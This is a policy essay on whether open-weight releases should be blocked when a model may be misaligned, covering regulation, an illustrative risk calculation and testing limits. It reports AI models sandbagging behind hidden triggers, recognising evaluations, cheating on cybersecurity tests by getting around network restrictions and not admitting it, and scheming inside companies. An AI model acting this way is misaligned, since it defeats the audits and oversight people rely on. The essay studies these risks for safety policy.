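If Meta rated a model high for loss of control and published the weights without reducing the risk, California's attorney general could sue it for failing to follow its own framework. The penalty could be up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company of Meta's size. The attorney general could also sue if Meta had made materially false statements about the risk. The Act doesn't give the state power to order the weights offline.

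If OpenAI published a model that undermined its safeguards but stayed below High in every Tracked Category, the attorney general would have a weaker case, because OpenAI's framework requires no response to such a model. A developer can also loosen its framework before a release, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. These rules give companies an incentive to write vague frameworks. xAI would have had trouble defending Grok Code Fast 1 against a binding limit of one in two, but "acceptable" is a much easier standard to meet.

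The European Commission has had stronger powers available since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to TechCentral.ie, the Commission can also require assessments before release. Crossing a company's own threshold would be good evidence that the company knew of a serious risk and did too little about it, though it is not itself an offence under the AI Act. The Commission could pursue a Chinese developer on the same basis if it offered the model in the EU.

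The United States has no comparable federal check. President Trump ordered a review process for advanced models in June 2026, but it is voluntary, and Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) reports that the administration missed its own August 1 deadline for announcing the details. Zuckerberg opposes a fixed timetable and would rather have developers share unfinished versions of a model with the government during training, which could reveal a problem while the weights are still private. A European recall order after publication could make Meta and the large hosting sites remove the files, but it would not reach copies people had already saved.

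## Whether reaching such a threshold should block publication

The main reason to block publication when a model might be misaligned is that nobody can take the weights back. The case for blocking publication is strong for models that could do severe harm by themselves, because tests for hidden tendencies miss too much. It is weak for less capable models, where a mistake would do little harm and outside researchers have a lot to gain from the weights.

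### The case for a block

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes three parts of oversight: auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. A developer that publishes the weights can't monitor the copies other people run, and can investigate an incident only if whoever ran the copy comes forward with records. Oversight then depends almost entirely on the audit before release.

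OpenAI's releases show how much control a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. Casper and colleagues point to an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which outside testers found excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

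A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but Tse and colleagues note that the correction works only if people choose to install it. They also warn that many applications may depend on the same few open models, so one unresolved flaw can cause related failures in all of them.

Dario Amodei made a similar argument in a July 2026 essay for Anthropic. He wrote that powerful models may have serious alignment problems and open weights potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but opposes a ban on open weights as a category.

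Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, comes closer to naming a threshold for autonomy. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* he argues that publishing weights will probably be harmful once models can speed up algorithmic progress by about 1.5 times, or can replicate and adapt by themselves. He is unsure whether anyone should campaign to block publication, partly because he doubts that large companies would want to publish such models, though he accepts that these companies might underestimate what a model can do.

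### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented, but they show why passing a test is worth less for an open-weight release. Suppose that 2% of models have a dangerous hidden tendency. A test catches 60% of those models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| Passed | 8 | 882 | 890 |
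| All models | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 890 models that pass, 8 are flawed, so a passing model has about a 0.9% chance of having the flaw. The test more than halves the original 2% risk but doesn't come close to removing it.

Suppose a flawed model does one unit of harm per month of use, and the developer discovers the flaw after three months. If the model is closed, the developer withdraws it and the total harm is 3 units. If the weights are public, people might keep using copies for three years, for a total of 36 units. Multiplying by the 0.9% chance gives an expected harm of about 0.03 units for each closed model that passes and 0.32 units for each open one.

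The open release therefore has twelve times the expected harm of the closed release, even though both models passed the same test. To bring the open release down to the closed release's level, its test would have to catch about 97% of flawed models instead of 60%.

The ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be smaller if most users quickly replaced the flawed model. If the model did all its harm on the first day, withdrawing it would not help, and the two releases would be equally harmful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, so the advantage of a closed release may also be shrinking. But a developer that notices a problem late can still withdraw a closed model.

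A flag is a better reason to delay publication and study the model than to ban publication permanently. In the other row of the table, only 12 of the 110 flagged models are flawed, so a permanent ban on every flagged model would block about eight sound models for each flawed one.

A second test with the same error rates would lower the remaining chance to about 0.4% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, but they might not be. A model that passed the first test because it recognised it as a test would probably pass the second for the same reason.

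### How well testers find hidden flaws

Researchers have no reliable detection rate to replace the invented 60%, but one experiment suggests that models that hide their abilities are hard to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models performed worse in tests unless their input contained a hidden trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious.

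In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It correctly classified one of the five models, a sandbagger. It wrongly flagged all three sound models and confidently reported that the other sandbagger, Cedar, was "the only model that should be deployed".

In the second phase the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar but no longer flagged the sandbagger it had caught in the first phase, and it still suspected two of the sound models. In each phase it found one of the two sandbaggers and raised far more false alarms than the invented test would.

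Two sandbagging models are too few to establish a detection rate, and the red team was trying to fool the testers. A model that learned to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch, particularly if it wrote down its reasoning, but it might also resist in ways these models didn't.

More encouragingly, training on a single correct example of the test task brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, though training on other tasks did not. The method is less useful for detecting sandbagging because it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, but a developer that only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to make that distinction. Testers can therefore measure hidden abilities fairly well when they have a correct answer to train on, but they have no equivalent method for open-ended tasks or for a tendency to deceive.

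Models can often tell when they are being tested, which is a further problem for tests of tendencies. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models to tell them apart. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best.

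These scores measure what a model can recognise when asked directly, but it may not recognise the same things unprompted, and recognising them may not change its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as before. But it also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. A developer might release a closed model cautiously without such an assessment and watch what happens, but the gap is much more serious before an open-weight release.

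### The case against a block

One objection is that a misaligned model may do most harm inside the company that built it, whether or not anyone publishes the weights. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, describes how a company could unknowingly use scheming models to automate its AI research, or even to replace its safety researchers. Apollo Research warns that such systems could become serious threats long before the public or regulators know about them. A rule about publication would not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, which, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), happened while OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on a benchmark.

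This is a good argument for stricter rules on internal use, and a developer that only blocked publication would leave the larger danger unaddressed. But publication can still add to the danger if other AI companies use the model in similar ways, and the original developer can't warn them individually because it doesn't know who they are.

Another objection is that open-weight models usually trail the frontier, so publishing one adds little risk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October, its page *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. AISI had estimated that gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

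Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the threat of an AI takeover from open weights is limited because open models lag closed ones by about six months. He argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that if closed models are aligned, they will have those months to warn people about dangerous open models and help them prepare. He is neutral on open weights and would rather wait for a small disaster to change people's minds than spend political capital on a ban now.

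Open models do lag behind closed ones, but Alexander's argument depends on the closed models being aligned, and he says nobody currently knows how to align AI. A model that lags can also do a lot of damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in its cyber index, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

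Comparing a model with those already available is also more useful for judging misuse risk than misalignment risk. If a criminal can already download one capable hacking model, a second one of similar ability may not help much. But a model that tends to sabotage its users' work causes that harm itself, even if many models without this flaw are available. The comparison is relevant only if the same people would otherwise have used a model with the same flaw.

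A company that acted alone in withholding its weights would still achieve less than it hoped if its users switched to a rival's open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to work. Global testing would be difficult to arrange, but that difficulty doesn't give a developer a good reason to publish a model it believes is dangerous.

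Supporters of open weights also argue that openness makes AI safer. Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while a broad community can examine open models and improve their safeguards. The signatories include Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and, according to Axios, Google and OpenAI.

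Greenblatt estimates that publishing models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic. He still thinks the benefits would probably be greater, because open weights help outside researchers work on alignment and make the public more aware of AI's dangers. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that chance could outweigh a very large number of deaths. He calls the benefit uncertain and does not advocate for such releases.

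The answer depends largely on how much outside research would reduce the risk, which Greenblatt doesn't try to calculate. He says the benefit of open weights would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Tse and colleagues likewise suggest structured access for vetted researchers or controlled downloads for approved users. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

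Selective access lets the company choose friendly researchers or restrict what they publish, as OpenAI did with METR's account of gpt-oss. Models that show signs of deception are also the ones alignment researchers would most like to study. A developer that blocks publication of such a model should therefore have to let independent researchers work with the weights on secure machines and publish what they find.

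The last objection is that the developer's alignment of a model matters little, because users can retrain it for good or ill. Alexander points out that anyone can download a model trained not to hack and retrain it to hack. The signatories of the Nvidia letter are more optimistic and expect the community to fix what developers get wrong.

Most people who download a model, however, will use it largely unchanged. Those who fine-tune it for their own work are unlikely to remove a hidden flaw by accident, since training on unrelated tasks did not remove the sandbagging in the auditing game. They could fix the flaw deliberately only if they knew about it. And if the developer's alignment work really does have little effect on how a published model behaves, the developer has to rely on the model's low capability instead, which would favour a stricter limit on publication.

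### What a rule on publication would need

Tse and colleagues come closest to such a rule. They adapt the Shanghai framework's three zones to open weights. A model belongs in the green zone only if the risk is acceptable even for maliciously retrained versions, and a yellow-zone model gets a restricted or staged release. Their own list of risks omits loss of control, but the red lines they take from the Shanghai framework include it. A model that crossed that red line would apparently stay unpublished, but they do not explain how to test whether an open-weight model has crossed it.

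A more complete rule would start by applying the threshold to fine-tuned copies of the model, including some fine-tuned on harmless data. The testers should have at least the resources of the strongest plausible outsider because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone.

The rule would need a separate finding on propensity and an estimate of how often the tests miss hidden flaws. A developer could estimate this by copying the auditing game, which means training hidden flaws into some models, mixing them with sound ones, and counting how many of the flawed models an independent team catches. Li and colleagues recommend reporting test results together with how easily models recognise the test. If the evaluators cannot reach a conclusion, the rule should treat the model as not having passed.

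It would also have to name a consequence for open release that differs from the one for closed release. One possible version is:

| Finding after fine-tuning | Closed release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability, no harmful tendency found | Allowed | Allowed |
| Low capability, harmful tendency found | Allowed with monitoring | Delayed until the developer fixes and retests the model |
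| High capability, no harmful tendency found | Allowed with monitoring | Access for independent researchers only |
| High capability, harmful tendency found | Delayed | Blocked |

The third row is the most contentious because it would keep many sound models closed. The justification is the remaining 0.9% in the worked example, which matters far more when a model can do severe harm and nobody can withdraw it.

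Exceptions would also need limits. Developers' existing clauses on marginal risk and expected benefit leave most of the judgement to the company. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other models because the baseline shifts and the comparison is tied to internal frameworks and made without external oversight. A better exception would compare the new model only with models whose weights are already public, keep the baseline fixed for a set period, and require the company to publish its reasoning before the weights. It would not apply to harmful tendencies.

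### A fixed ceiling or a case-by-case argument

A developer could set a fixed capability ceiling, for instance by refusing to publish any model that, after fine-tuning, can keep copies of itself running against its operators' wishes. Outsiders could check such a rule fairly easily, and fine-tuning the model on the test task would make it hard for the model to stay under the ceiling by sandbagging.

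A capability ceiling would miss a less capable model that behaves badly. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports on a UK AISI study that gave five leading models 475 test runs each. All five cheated, for example by getting around network restrictions, and the stronger models were no more likely to cheat than the weaker ones. AISI thinks cheating depends more on how developers trained and aligned the models than on capability. When asked, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. It doesn't believe that the models meant to deceive anyone.

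A ceiling can also be set too low, which keeps useful and harmless agents from people who want to run them privately. If it is too high, or if someone later finds a tool that makes published models much more capable, the developer can lower it only for future releases. Commercial pressure would mostly push the ceiling up, since more products would reach it with each new generation of models.

The alternative is a safety argument for each release, much like Google DeepMind's safety cases. Such an argument can account for cheating and deception, and can allow the release of a sound model even if it is very capable. But it relies on tests that the model may recognise, and the developer has an interest in finding the argument convincing.

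Experts can disagree about such an argument, as they did over Google DeepMind's reports on Gemini 4. The company concluded that Argon and Carbon were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm. Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied in November 2026 that the reports don't demonstrate a low risk of losing control. With a closed model, the company can respond to critics, run more tests and restrict the model if the critics turn out to be right. An argument for publishing weights has to be right the first time because the company can't recall them afterwards.

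An assessment made before deployment also has to remain correct afterwards. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a model whose motivations are largely benign at first can develop dangerous ones during deployment, so the earlier assessment may not be enough. The post is about models inside AI companies, but a developer would have even less chance of noticing this change in copies of a published model that it cannot see.

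The two designs work better together, because a ceiling limits how much harm a flawed model can do, and requiring a safety argument lowers the chance that a published model is flawed. A developer could publish a model below a fairly low ceiling after basic tests for harmful tendencies. Publishing a model above it would require a safety argument that independent reviewers accept and that doesn't depend on monitoring. With today's tests, few developers could make that argument for a model able to cause severe harm by itself, so the ceiling would decide most cases.
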